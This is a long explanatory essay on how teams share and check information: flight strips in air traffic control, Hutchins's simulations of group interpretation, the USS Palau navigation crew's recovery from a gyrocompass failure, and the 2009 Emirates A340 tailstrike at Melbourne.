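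These ways of keeping informed also change with the workload. The room at Athis Mons was quiet when there was little traffic and grew louder as traffic increased and controllers chatted, but it became quieter again at the busiest times because they said only what was essential. Colleagues therefore had less to overhear when they most needed to help one another. Writing on the flight strips may not make up for this. A French study that Mackay cites found that controllers wrote more as traffic grew and they talked less, but she found that they wrote more in medium traffic and kept writing to a minimum under stress. Her team saw controllers touching and moving the strips under all conditions, so a neighbour could still see which flights they were dealing with.

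### From paper to screens

Engineers who wanted to replace the paper strips saw them mainly as carriers of information, and some argued that selecting a menu item with a mouse was equivalent to writing on paper. Mackay warned that replacing the strips on this basis would preserve the information but lose much of the coordination between controllers. The prototypes she knew of reduced the overlap between controllers' roles, partly because of how people had to enter and view the data, which threatened the checks controllers made on each other's work. She also feared that a single screen would remove the cues at the edge of a controller's vision, and that slower data entry would draw attention from the traffic.

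Her own visits gave some support to these warnings. The centre at Maastricht had replaced the paper strips in its simplest sectors with images on a screen. Over two days, the only person she saw using the electronic strips was a student taking his qualification test. Controllers told her the strips were useless because they sorted themselves. Every controller still wrote notes by hand on a pad. At the Amsterdam approach centre, her host said controllers "never write on strips anymore", but about 80% of the roughly 50 used strips he gave her had handwriting on them.

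Maastricht's sectors were also much simpler than those around Paris. Aircraft stayed in them for two to five minutes, compared with an average of 25 minutes or more at Athis Mons, so controllers had less need to plan ahead. Maastricht controllers could apparently manage without strips, but a designer can infer little from this about whether Paris controllers could.

The Lancaster group's computer scientists and sociologists tried to build on the group's findings with a prototype meant to keep the useful features of paper, but according to Martin it did not lead to a new operational system. Mackay proposed keeping the paper and linking it to the computer, and her team developed a prototype called Caméléon.

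Other researchers were less worried. In the United States, Flight Safety Foundation (1996) reported on research concluding that the workload controllers saved by not marking strips appeared to outweigh what they lost. But one controller's marks may also save a neighbour from having to ask. For *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?*, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues had experts record about 220 hours of live work at five American centres. Controllers said the marks helped them both to remember and to communicate. The same team later found, in *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic* (2004), that some uses of the strips depended on altitude, staffing and how the controllers in a team cooperated. A design that suited one team could therefore fail to support another.

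In *The Coordinative Functions of Flight Strips*, Berndtsson and Normark (1999) studied the Copenhagen centre, where controllers coordinated through paper strips, a flight plan database and closed-circuit television. They concluded that further computerisation could succeed if the new system preserved what these tools did for coordination. In *Electronic flight data in airport traffic control towers*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Truitt (2006) reached a similar view and added that a well-designed electronic system could reduce the work of entering and sharing data.

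Later systems kept more of the old layout. *Flight Progress Strips*, a reference article, explains that electronic strips usually look like paper ones and that controllers arrange them similarly. Electronic strips remove the problem of poor handwriting, and a change of colour can show that a controller has updated a field, agreed it with a colleague or passed it to the pilot. A controller in another building can see the change immediately, which was not possible with paper strips.

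Electronic coordination also reduces overhearing. When the British air traffic service NATS moved its London terminal control room from paper to a system called EXCDS, it expected fewer telephone calls between controllers to be a main benefit. NATS's *Replacing paper strips with digital* (2017) describes those calls as very time-consuming and says the new system must make clear to everyone what controllers have and have not agreed. This matters more once the calls stop, because neighbouring controllers who used to overhear an agreement now have to look for it on a screen.

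Few researchers have checked whether the early warnings about replacing paper flight strips came true. Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger (2020) knew of no study that had done so before their own, *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems*. They observed and interviewed controllers at European centres for lower airspace, where digital strips had replaced paper. Controllers recorded information faster than on paper, but their radio workload remained high. They still picked up unspoken information from the radio, such as cues about a pilot's situation, and combined it with cues from several displays. Some controllers kept closely to the standard way of using the system and others adapted it, much as paper users had differed in how they marked their strips.

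These results suggest that the old practices neither collapsed nor simply moved from paper to screens. They do not establish whether the change made the work safer. The study was qualitative and compared its findings with published accounts of earlier work in other control rooms, so differences between the centres could explain some of what it found.

The United States is replacing paper flight strips in its control towers with digital ones. FedScoop's *A look at the digital flight strip system used by the FAA* reports that the rollout began in November 2022, reached its 18th airport in Austin in 2026 and should cover nearly 90 by 2028. Leidos, which supplies the system, designed the on-screen strips to look like paper ones and lets controllers drag them where they want, avoiding the automatic sorting that Maastricht's controllers disliked. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin airport to receive new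 air traffic control system*, an FAA official says that controllers use about 55,000 paper strips a day and that those who have switched "don't want to go back". Paper remains the backup if everything else fails.

By the time Atlanta became the 26th airport to switch from flight strips to touchscreens, the FAA was also saying that controllers would need to look down less to update flight information, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta airport upgrades air traffic control system to boost safety*. This is plausible but hard to assess, because earlier studies of towers found that controllers spend anywhere from 35% to 80% of their time looking down. The claim also concerns each controller's own attention rather than coordination between controllers. A touchscreen at every desk shares the data widely, but it removes the strip that one controller hands to another, and the handover is when both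 know that responsibility has changed.

The public evidence from these towers is mostly statements by the agency and its supplier. AVweb's *Electronic Flight Strips Introduced at DCA Tower* notes that Washington's Reagan National Airport received the system the same week in 2026 that the NTSB published its final report on the January 2025 midair collision nearby. That report examined controllers' workload, communications and information-sharing, but the timing is not evidence that paper strips contributed to the accident.

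Because the schedule is staggered, researchers could compare handover mistakes, telephone calls and time spent looking down in towers that have switched with those in towers still waiting, and then follow the second group as it changes over. The FAA did not choose the order at random, so the comparison would have to allow for differences in traffic and staffing. Researchers could also film the controllers to see whether they still notice one another's work when they no longer pass paper between them.

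## When more communication makes a group's judgement worse

Overhearing spreads a decision quickly through a control room, and it would spread a mistake just as quickly. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins uses a computer simulation to test the common assumption that a group judges better when its members communicate more. Under the heading *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence*, he concludes that more communication is "not always in principle better than less". His 1991 chapter, *The social organization of distributed cognition*, also describes the simulation.

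The simulation is about how a team interprets a situation when the evidence fits more than one account. Hutchins has in mind teams such as a nuclear power plant shift, a flight crew or a ship's bridge crew, who have to agree on what is happening.

### A person as a small network

Each simulated person is a small network of linked units. Each unit stands for a hypothesis, and its level of activity shows how strongly the person believes it. A link represents either support, where belief in one hypothesis raises belief in the other, or conflict, where belief in one lowers belief in the other.

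Suppose a sailor sees another ship's lights at night. The beliefs "it is heading towards us" and "the gap is closing fast" support each other. So do "it is going our way" and "the gap is closing slowly", but both conflict with the first pair. The computer repeatedly adjusts each unit according to its neighbours and the incoming evidence until the activity stops changing. The network usually ends with one pair strongly active and the other suppressed. Hutchins calls such a consistent set of beliefs an interpretation. Researchers call the procedure constraint satisfaction because it searches for a state that violates as few links as possible.

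This design produces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Once "it is heading towards us" becomes the stronger interpretation, it suppresses the units that conflict with it, so evidence for the other interpretation has little effect. Psychologists have since used the same kind of network to explain bias in individuals. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, describe the process as overwhelmingly adaptive but say it goes wrong when incorrect or overweighted elements dominate the network.

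Hutchins connected several networks into a community and varied six things:

- the links inside each network, which represent what a person has learned to associate;
- the evidence each network receives;
- each network's beliefs at the start;
- which networks communicate with which;
- how persuasive they are, meaning how strongly one network's beliefs push on another's;
- when they communicate.

Without communication, each network follows its own confirmation bias. Networks that differ in their links, evidence or starting beliefs are likely to reach different interpretations, so the community considers more possibilities than any single member. Hutchins says this diversity is fairly easy to produce if communication is not too rich.

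He then restarted the same community several times, making its members more persuasive each time. The networks moved towards an interpretation faster and in groups, some to one interpretation and some to the other. Once there, they responded only a little to further evidence. He compares the extreme case to the "megamind" in Isaac Asimov's fiction, and thinks such a mind would be more prone to confirmation bias than any individual. He answers "perhaps" to the question of whether real people could ever communicate richly enough for this to happen.

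### Three observers and a ship's lights

An example with invented numbers shows how the effect arises. Three observers are trying to judge whether another ship is approaching them or travelling in the same direction. Each has a score, which is positive if they think it is approaching and negative if they think it is going the same way. The further the score is from zero, the more confident they are.

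The ship is in fact approaching. Observer A's first impression scores −4, while B's and C's score +1. Every minute, each observer receives a clue worth +1. Observers add a clue that agrees with their current view and ignore one that conflicts with it, which is a crude form of confirmation bias. When they talk, all three adopt the average of their scores.

| Moment | Talk at once (A, B, C) | Talk after three clues (A, B, C) |
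|---|---|---|
| First impressions | −4, +1, +1 | −4, +1, +1 |
| After the early talk | −0.67 each | No talk yet |
| After one clue | −0.67 each | −4, +2, +2 |
| After two clues | −0.67 each | −4, +3, +3 |
| After three clues | −0.67 each | −4, +4, +4 |
| After the late talk | No change | +1.33 each |

If A, B and C talk immediately, A's confidence outweighs the other two. B and C give up the correct view, and all three then ignore any clue that could restore it. If they wait, A remains wrong, but B and C collect enough evidence to outweigh A when they talk.

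How persuasive the observers are also matters. Suppose they move only part of the way towards the average in the early talk. If they move less than 60% of the way, B and C keep the correct view. Above that, both change their minds.

The example depends on a bias so severe that observers ignore conflicting clues. If they gave those clues a fifth of their value, the group that talked immediately would reach the correct view after the fourth clue. It would still get there later than the other group, and the delay could matter if the ships were about to collide.

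Early talk can also help. If A had started at +4, and B and C at −1, talking immediately would have given all three a correct score of +0.67. Waiting would have left B and C wrong until the late talk. Early, persuasive communication commits the group to whatever its first impressions favour on balance, so whether it helps depends on how good those impressions are.

### From several interpretations to one decision

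A group that holds several interpretations still has to act on one. It can give one person the authority to decide. Hutchins notes that if the others' interpretations never reach that person, the group's wider search "might as well have never happened", because the decision is then just an individual's. In the example, this would happen if A were the captain and B and C said nothing.

Hutchins also simulated an authority who receives input from all the other members, while they receive none from one another. The authority's view followed the overall weight of the members' views, and could switch from one interpretation to the other as that weight shifted. In this arrangement, the members judge separately and the authority combines their judgements, although a few very persuasive members could sway the authority towards the wrong interpretation.

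Hutchins illustrates the first arrangement with a ship collision in which someone in the group had the correct interpretation, but it never reached the person in charge. The loss of the cutter *Cuyahoga* in Chesapeake Bay on the night of 20 October 1978 may be another such case. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCGC Cuyahoga, M/V Santa Cruz II (Argentinean)* (1979) describes how the captain misread the lights of an oncoming cargo ship and turned left into its path. Eleven of the 29 people on the cutter died. In his statement, the captain reported one white light and one red, but another person on the bridge, Fairchild, testified to seeing two white lights and one red. Large ships usually carry two white lights on separate masts, and their alignment helps an observer judge the ship's heading.

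Fairchild may not have realised what the second white light meant, in which case nobody had the correct interpretation to pass on. The captain declined to testify about the collision, and the Coast Guard could not determine why he misread the lights. It also found that he probably had a lung disease that can disturb vision and judgement, but could not establish whether it affected him that night. The cutter's wheelhouse had no radar display that could have shown whether he was reading the lights correctly, though a new radar with such a display was due five days later.

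Groups without a single authority need some other rule for making decisions. Hutchins considers voting and the Quaker practice of acting only when everyone agrees. In the example, B and C would correctly outvote A even before the late talk. Under the unanimity rule, the three would wait indefinitely unless they talked, since A ignores every clue.

Delaying a decision can do harm, and a later model suggests that some bias can shorten the delay. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) reports a simulation of how people exchange arguments about energy, in which weaker bias slowed the group's decision and could leave it undecided for a long time. The paper proposes that a certain level of bias may have evolved because groups often need to act together, even on an imperfect choice. A crew with another ship closing on it has this need, while a team planning next month's voyage has time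 to keep discussing.

### Later simulations

Smart and Shadbolt tested the effects of frequency and timing separately in *Modelling the Dynamics of Team Sensemaking* (2012). Four simulated agents had to decide whether an unknown animal was a cat or a bird. Each had units for "cat", "bird" and four features, with links like those in Hutchins's networks. All the agents began by expecting a bird, at a strength of 0.5, and then received weak and conflicting evidence:

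| Agent | Evidence for a cat (fur, meowing) | Evidence for a bird (feathers) | Belief without communication | Belief with constant communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Cat | Bird |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | Cat | Bird |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | Undecided | Bird |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | Bird | Bird |
| Total | 1.7 | 0.7 | | |

The evidence favoured a cat, but when the agents communicated in every one of 20 rounds, all four quickly decided it was a bird. When they communicated in every fourth round, the results were similar to those without communication, although agents A and B were less sure it was a cat.

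In a longer run of 30 rounds, the agents could communicate only in rounds 1 to 5 or only in rounds 16 to 20. Early communication again led them all to believe in the bird, while late communication left their beliefs much as they were without any communication. This agrees with Hutchins about timing. Late communication preserved the correct view, but the group did not all share it, because D still believed in the bird.

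A rough sum suggests why frequent communication misled the agents. All four share one assumption, which adds 0.5 to the support for the bird. If it counts once, the bird has 0.7 plus 0.5, or 1.2, which is less than the cat's 1.7. If it counts once for each agent, the bird has 2.7, which is more than the cat. Agents who hear their own assumption repeated by three others treat it as new support. The network's calculation is more complicated than this, but people in a group can make the same mistake when they all start from the same briefing.

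Smart and Shadbolt also compared agents who shared only their beliefs about features with agents who shared only their conclusions. Under constant communication, all four agents ended up believing in the bird in both cases, so Smart and Shadbolt judged that the difference mattered little. In their results, though, A, B and C were more confident when they shared conclusions. Their average final belief in the bird was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.47 when they shared features.

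The agents received all their evidence at the start, so the experiment does not test Hutchins's claim that once a group has settled, it resists later evidence. The researchers also chose to give the agents a wrong starting expectation. With a correct one, constant communication would probably have helped.

In *A Model of Collective Interpretation*, Gavetti and Warglien (2015) simulated people who interpret a situation by matching it with remembered ones, and varied how much weight each person gives to others' interpretations. As this weight increased, the group's accuracy rose to a peak, then fell because members conformed too much. The best weight depended on the situation. Ambiguous situations made groups vulnerable to conformity, since everyone had many chances to form a wrong impression. Novel situations called for more attention to others, because members could together reach an interpretation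 that none of them had held before.

A simulation of scientists choosing between theories gave results further from Hutchins's. According to the preliminary findings in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (2016), groups of similar agents that always shared information were faster than those that shared it less often, and about as successful. Similar agents who shared nothing did worst. Without sharing, mixed groups did much better than uniform ones, which fits Hutchins's point that diversity widens the search. Unlike in Hutchins's account, sharing apparently did not destroy that benefit in this model.

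### What the networks leave out

The simulated networks in UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5* pass levels of belief directly to one another. The first half of the chapter shows that real navigators instead work out together what a message means, using whatever is available in the setting. A sailor who hears "it's going our way" can ask which lights the speaker saw, and may learn that the claim rests on a glance or on something a third person said. Such questions help keep the group from counting one impression several times, and the networks cannot ask them.

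Real people also learn whom to trust. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) presents a model in which members' influence depends on how well they have judged in the past. If B and C knew that A often misread lights, A's confidence would sway them less early in the discussion. But learning this takes time, and many airline crews have only just met.

Hutchins cites one human study that fits his argument. Buckhout (1982) had groups of people who had witnessed the same crime write a joint description of the suspect. The group descriptions were more complete than individual ones but contained significantly more wrong or stereotyped details. This supports the idea that a group can confidently adopt errors its members would not have made alone. However, a group may also collect more errors simply because it collects more details, even if its members don't influence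 each other. The study also does not show whether talking earlier or later would have changed the result.

Studies disagree about whether communication makes people's numerical estimates more accurate. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) attributes the confusion to the assumption that communication either always helps or always hurts. Its theory predicts that communication will reliably improve the average estimate when everyone is equally influential. When a few members have most of the influence, the result depends on whether they are likely to pull the group in the right direction. Under favourable conditions, conversation can improve accuracy more than an exchange of numbers does, so the best format depends on the task.

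The three observers in the example had equal influence because all adopted the plain average of their scores. The early talk still misled B and C, because A's first score was extreme enough to pull the average below zero. A vote would have ignored how confident A was. Members of a bridge crew have unequal influence, because the captain's opinion carries rank as well as information, and a captain who speaks first may never hear what the others would have said.

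## How a crew reorganises its work after an instrument fails

In his simulations, Hutchins decided who communicated with whom. A real crew can change this in the middle of a job, and one did so while he was filming it on the bridge of the *Palau*. The ship lost steam as it was entering San Diego harbour. According to the opening chapter of *Cognition in the Wild*, this cut off propulsion and electrical power and left the crew unable to steer for a time in a narrow channel. The main gyrocompass also failed. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) examines how the navigation team coped, and chapter 8 of *Cognition in the Wild* returns to the incident.

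The team could not put the work aside until the power came back, because the ship was still moving and they needed to know its position. Latour, who reviewed the book, contrasts the navigators with the shoppers in Jean Lave's research on everyday arithmetic, who abandon a sum when they cannot find the answer.

### The true-bearing calculation

The gyrocompass had been doing part of the team's work. It kept the scale in each alidade lined up with true north. Without it, the sailors could still measure a landmark's direction relative to the ship's bow, and the ship still had a magnetic compass, which needs no electricity. To turn these readings into something the plotter could use, the team had to work out a sum for every landmark. Hutchins gives it in *Enaction, imagination, and insight*:

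true bearing = compass heading + deviation + magnetic variation + relative bearing

| Term | Meaning | Where the crew finds it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass heading (C) | The direction the ship is pointing, according to the magnetic compass | The compass at the helm | 225 |
| Deviation (D) | The compass error that comes from its magnetic surroundings on the ship, which changes with the heading | A card near the compass | +3 |
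| Magnetic variation (V) | The angle between magnetic north and true north in that area | The chart | +14 |
| Relative bearing (RB) | The landmark's direction, clockwise from the ship's bow | The sights on the wings of the bridge | One for each landmark |

Corrections to the east count as positive and those to the west as negative. In the example, the ship is heading southwest and has three landmarks around it, each 2,000 yards away. Its true heading is 225 + 3 + 14, or 242. The crew adds each relative bearing to this and subtracts 360 if the total is more than a full circle:

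| Landmark | Relative bearing | True bearing | Result if the crew leaves out deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 108 | 350 | 347 |
| Second | 350 | 592 − 360 = 232 | 229 |
| Third | 241 | 483 − 360 = 123 | 120 |

The 3-degree deviation and the third landmark's 120 come from the real incident, and the other numbers are invented.

The new method also made timing more important, because a relative bearing changes as soon as the ship turns. Someone therefore had to read the magnetic compass at the moment the bearing takers read their sights. If a ship is turning at 18 degrees a minute, a heading that is ten seconds old makes every bearing calculated from it wrong by 3 degrees.

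### Nine additions or five

Each true bearing is the sum of four terms, so it takes three additions. A crew that works out three bearings separately does nine additions for every fix. But three of the terms (compass heading, deviation and variation) are the same for all the landmarks. If the crew adds these first, it has the ship's true heading after two additions and needs only one more for each bearing, five in all. For *n* landmarks, the separate method takes 3*n* additions and the shared one takes *n* + 2.

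The difference between nine additions and five matters more than it seems to, because the sailors were doing three-digit sums under pressure. If a sailor gets one addition in 50 wrong, about one fix in six will contain at least one error with nine additions, compared with about one in ten with five. A drawback of the shared method is that an error in the true heading turns all three lines on the chart by the same amount, while an error in a single bearing spoils only one line.

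Some partial sums are easier to check than others. The compass heading, deviation and variation add up to the true heading, which the plotter can compare with the direction of the channel on the chart. Variation plus a relative bearing is not the direction of anything, so a sailor who gets that sum wrong has nothing to compare it with.

The team went through what Hutchins calls a "rather chaotic search" of different ways to do the calculation and divide it between people, although a planner with enough time could have worked out a procedure and written instructions. Four terms can be added in 24 orders, and two people can share the three additions in eight ways, which gives at least 192 arrangements. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a course guide to the chapter, reports that the team tried 13 orderings of the terms, and links the way the team organised the calculation to the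 pattern in which data became available. The numbers came from different places, and sailors tend to begin with the ones they have. If a relative bearing arrives over the telephone before anyone has called out the heading, the recorder may well start by adding the variation to it, even though this is a poor way to begin.

### Thirty-eight lines without deviation

The calculation that the team was rearranging was also wrong, because for the first 38 lines of position the team used versions of the formula that left out deviation. The lines on the chart formed larger and larger triangles. The plotter complained to a colleague about the monstrous triangles and said he was trying to work out which line was off. They checked each line for at least one possible error and found nothing.

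The example shows why looking for one bad line would not have worked. With deviation left out, all three bearings are 3 degrees too small, and the lines form a triangle with sides of about 320, 390 and 415 yards. Correcting a single line by 3 degrees makes the triangle only about a third smaller. To close it completely by moving one line, the plotter would have to turn that line by 8 to 11 degrees, and the resulting fix would be 180 to 260 yards from the ship.

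Hutchins used his video to reconstruct the seconds in which the plotter found the cause. The plotter put a finger on one landmark and turned the arm of the hoey slightly clockwise around it, to see where a line would have to go to make the triangle smaller. He did the same at the second landmark, again clockwise. Then he said the bearing of the third landmark, "one two zero", picked up the hoey and began moving its arm towards 120. Before he got there he breathed in sharply, put the tool down and looked up. He went to read the deviation card at the helm and came back saying "add three to everything". He replotted the three lines with 3 degrees added to each and got the small triangle he wanted.

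Hutchins thinks the plotter's hands helped him find the answer. On the hoey's scale, the numbers increase clockwise. The plotter had just turned two lines clockwise, so he may still have been expecting that movement when he looked at 120, and therefore seen that the third bearing also needed a slightly larger number. The deviation card supplies a small number that improves every line. In *Robust Embodied Navigation*, Hutchins hypothesises more broadly that teams adapt well to disturbances partly because of how navigators use their bodies.

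The movements are on video, but Hutchins calls the link between them and the idea speculation. Every navigator learns about deviation, so the plotter may have remembered it after checking everything else. Hutchins considers the words "noticed" and "remembered" but prefers "discovered" because the crew was searching for something that would improve the fixes. It is not possible to tell from the video which explanation is right. An experimenter could give navigators the same faulty chart, let only half of them handle the tools, and compare how long each group takes to think of deviation.

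The crew did not all share this understanding. The bearing timer, who signals when to take the sights, heard the new instruction and asked whether they were adding three because they were "shooting relative", meaning taking relative bearings. The plotter said no, it was because of the southwest heading. The reason matters after a turn, because deviation changes with heading. The bearing timer could have added 3 correctly that afternoon without knowing when to stop. If the deviation on the new heading were 1 degree west, continuing to add 3 would put every bearing out by 4 degrees, which shifts a line by 140 yards at a distance of 2,000 yards.

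### Whether anyone planned the new arrangement

Once the team included deviation in its calculations, it gradually became able to plot accurate positions again and settled into a stable way of working. Hutchins remarks that, in retrospect, the arrangement looks like just what one would hope a designer could produce. But he thinks it could be quite misleading to explain it in the usual way, by supposing that a designer or the team's members thought about the work and planned it.

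Hutchins accepts that conscious thought produced some of the changes. The plotter's correction for deviation is a clear example, because he looked for a cause, found one and told the others. Hutchins's claim is mainly about the division of labour. He argues that each person adjusted to what looked like the demands of their own task, and that these adjustments added up to a good arrangement for the team. The members may have understood the solution afterwards, but in his words it was first "discovered by the organization itself".

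An example with invented details shows how this could happen. Suppose the recorder adds the compass heading to each relative bearing and passes the total to the plotter, who adds 17 for deviation and variation. That makes two additions for each landmark, or six for a fix, since the plotter has already combined the two corrections. On one fix the third bearing is late. While waiting, the plotter adds 17 to the heading, which he has just heard the helmsman call out, and asks the recorder to pass on the last relative bearing unchanged. This saves the recorder an addition, so on the next fix the recorder passes on all three bearings that way. The fix now takes four additions, one for the heading and one for each bearing. The plotter wanted to fill a pause and the recorder was glad to do less arithmetic. Neither had counted the additions or compared the two methods.

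The course guide's evidence for Hutchins's view is that no representation of the team's overall activity guided the changes. The 13 orderings also support this view, because someone who had the whole calculation in mind would probably have moved to a good method fairly directly. That person would also have had to tell the others what to do. The bearing timer's question suggests that at least one member was doing the work without fully understanding it.

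But a recording can only show that nobody announced a plan. People often try several methods while consciously looking for a better one, so 13 attempts do not rule out deliberate search. In later work, Hutchins also concedes that his 1995 analysis did not explain how the plotter discovered the missing term, and that nothing in the earlier calculations showed that the team was close to finding it. If the plotter's thinking about deviation left no trace in the calculations until he acted, somebody's thinking about the division of labour might also have left none.

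The plotter could correct the bearings alone, but changing who does which part of the sum involves other people, and this difference favours Hutchins. A member with a plan would have had to give instructions or negotiate, and the research team's several audio recorders on the bridge would probably have captured some of that. The absence of planning talk is therefore fairly good evidence that no one had designed the whole arrangement. It is weaker evidence that nobody understood any of it, since the plotter could have seen the advantage of keeping a running heading without thinking about the recorder's job. Hutchins's "clearly" is therefore too strong for the order of discovery, although his account of the division of labour is more plausible than a secret plan.

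Researchers could use a bridge simulator to test whether a crew's new division of work forms before or after its members can describe it. They could switch off the gyrocompass for a number of teams, pause the exercise every few minutes, and ask each member separately to write down who was doing which part of the calculation. On Hutchins's account, the teams' work should settle into a stable pattern before most members can describe it. If one member's description regularly comes first and the others then follow it, the ordinary explanation is better. Giving half the teams two minutes to plan at the start would also show whether planning saves time or just delays the first fix.

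### What made the adaptation possible

The magnetic compass, the deviation card and the chart supplied every term in the formula, and the formula was standard knowledge. So the crew had to reorganise a calculation, which is much easier than inventing one.

Overlapping skills normally let a senior sailor catch a junior's mistake. After the instrument failed, they let the crew share the new arithmetic. Nobody adds up bearings in the usual fix cycle, so the sums were not part of anyone's job. Because several members knew how to handle bearings, any of them could take over an addition when a colleague fell behind and hand the work back later. If each person had known only one task, the plotter would have had to do all the arithmetic or stop to teach it.

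The crew members could also see and hear most of the work. The plotter talked to himself as he plotted, and the bearing timer learned of the 3-degree correction by overhearing him. The timer could ask about it at once and have his misunderstanding corrected in one sentence. If the two had been in separate rooms exchanging only finished bearings, the plotter could have added 3 degrees to every line without anyone else learning why, and the next person to take over the chart might have left the correction out again.

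Bazerman notes in his review that the improvised procedures soon became regular. The crew still had its shared training and fixed roles after the gyrocompass failed. Its members still sighted three landmarks, passed the readings to the chart and drew the lines, so only the middle of the process had to change. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) cite Hutchins's study among a growing body of research that connects routines with flexibility, against the view that a routine works like a computer program. They also say that little of this work identifies the mechanisms. Hutchins's incident points to some possible mechanisms, but it involved one crew on one day, and he could not test whether the team would have recovered without its overlapping skills or shared chart table.

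Luck may have mattered too, because the crew relied on the triangles to detect the error in its calculation. In the example, the three landmarks lie on a circle of 2,000 yards' radius with the ship at its centre. If the ship had been on that circle instead, the missing deviation would have turned all three lines so that they still met at a point, about 210 yards from the ship's real position. The plotter would have seen what looked like a perfect fix and had no reason to check the deviation card.

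## Accidents in which shared representations misled the crew

The *Palau*'s plotter looked for a mistake because the triangles on his chart were too big. Other crews have kept using a wrong number because whatever they compared it with seemed to agree, and still others have misread plenty of signs of trouble. Investigators of three accidents recorded enough detail to trace a misleading representation through the crew.

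### A weight 100 tonnes too low

On the night of 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people aboard tried to take off from Melbourne for Dubai. Its tail scraped the runway, and it left the ground only after passing the runway's end, then hit a light and several antennae before it gained height. The crew climbed to 7,000 feet, jettisoned fuel and landed safely. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), traced the accident to one wrong digit.

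Airliners usually take off with less than full thrust, which reduces engine wear. The crew uses the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather to calculate how much thrust the flight needs and at what speed to raise the nose. On this aircraft the first officer did so on a laptop that was not connected to the aircraft's computer, so he had to type in the weight. The aircraft's computer gave 361.9 tonnes. He meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9, but he typed 262.9.

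The investigators later entered both weights into one of the laptops from the flight:

| Laptop result | For 262.9 tonnes | For 362.9 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which to raise the nose | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| Temperature setting (higher means less thrust) | 74°C | 43°C |
| Green dot speed | 225 knots | 265 knots |

Green dot speed is the speed at which the aircraft gets the most lift for its drag with flaps and wheels retracted. It depends mainly on weight, so the airline used it to catch gross errors. The square-root rule for landing speeds also approximates it here: 225 × √(362.9 ÷ 262.9) is about 264 knots.

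The wrong weight then went through a series of steps, and several of them could have exposed it:

| Step | What the crew compared | Could it reveal the wrong weight? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer copies the laptop's results onto the flight plan | Nothing | No | The plan now also has the wrong weight |
| Captain checks what the first officer typed | The laptop and the aircraft's computer | Yes | He reads the runway details aloud, goes on in silence, and other activity distracts him |
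| The pilots compare the two weights aloud | The laptop and the aircraft's computer | Yes | They leave this step out |
| Captain enters the speeds and temperature, and the first officer checks them | The aircraft's computer and the flight plan | No, because both sets came from the laptop | The figures agree |
| First officer reads both weights aloud | The aircraft's computer and the flight plan | Yes | He reads 361.9, then 326.9, and changes the second to 362.9 |
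| First officer reads the green dot speed aloud | The aircraft's computer and the laptop's figure | Yes | He reads 265, and the captain confirms it although the laptop had given 225 |

The simplest check was to compare the weights aloud, and the crew probably missed it because the first officer was confirming the departure clearance by radio while the captain had the laptop. Reading both weights aloud later came closest to catching the error. The first officer stumbled over the number on the flight plan, thought he had copied it wrongly from the laptop, and changed it. The original number was a record of what he had typed, so changing it removed evidence of the error.

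The pilots should have accepted the green dot speed only if the two figures were within 2 knots of each other, but they differed by 40 knots. The ATSB suggests that the captain may have overlooked the difference because both numbers ended in 5.

The crew had one last chance to catch the error, by noticing how slowly the aircraft was gaining speed. With the right settings it would have reached 161 knots after 2,065 metres. Instead it took 2,496 metres to reach 145 knots, and it needed about 160 to leave the ground. No instrument showed the pilots their acceleration, and the regulations did not require one. All four pilots in the cockpit felt that the take-off was typical of a heavy A340. The operating pilots realised only near the end of the runway that something was wrong. The captain then selected full thrust, and the aircraft was airborne three seconds later.

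According to slides by Ballard (2021), an investigator at the bureau, the crew found the wrong weight themselves while preparing to land, more than half an hour after the error began.

### Copies and independent sources

The first officer compared the aircraft's settings with the flight plan, but both had been copied from the laptop's output. That check can catch a slip in typing the speeds but not an error in the weight used to calculate them. A pilot who hears every figure match may become more confident in a calculation that nobody has tested.

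Comparing two figures is a useful check only if they reached the crew by different routes. The ATSB found a check that could fail this way in the airline's procedures, which allowed the captain to take the green dot speed from either the laptop or a printed handbook. If he looked it up in the handbook under the correct weight, it would match the speed from the aircraft's computer, because both would be based on the correct weight. The crew would then have completed a check meant to catch laptop errors without using any figure from the laptop.

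To illustrate with invented numbers, if first officers mistyped one weight in 1,000, comparing copies of the mistyped figure would catch none of the errors. A check against the aircraft's own weight that caught 19 errors in 20 would leave one flight in 20,000 with a wrong weight. Two such checks would leave one in 400,000, assuming that whatever made a crew miss one did not also make it miss the other.

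At Melbourne that assumption failed. Four steps in the table drew on separate sources, but the same two pilots missed or skipped all of them within a short period, when they were busy and expected the numbers to match. The first officer had thought the temperature from the laptop "looked high". He meant to look into it, but other tasks distracted him, and he believed later checks would reveal any mistake. A long series of checks can therefore make each one less effective if the people doing them rely on the others to catch mistakes.

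The pilots also lacked an expectation of what the figures should be, and expectation is one of the four things that Seifert and Hutchins say a person needs to detect an error. The investigators found that take-off speeds had varied by more than 50 knots across 87 flights that the four pilots had made in the previous two months. All four had seen figures very like the wrong ones on the same type of aircraft. The captain and first officer said that the figures had become "just numbers" to them. They also flew a smaller A340 with a maximum take-off weight of 275 tonnes, for which 262.9 tonnes would be an ordinary heavy take-off weight.

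The ATSB found that the two main factors were that the crew did not detect the wrong weight and did not notice the poor acceleration until very late. It attributed the missed checks largely to distraction and to the effect of expectation on simple comparisons of numbers. The bureau's research and a French study found at least one serious case of this kind a year over the previous 20 years, including the 2004 crash of a cargo flight at Halifax, Canada, which killed all seven people aboard.

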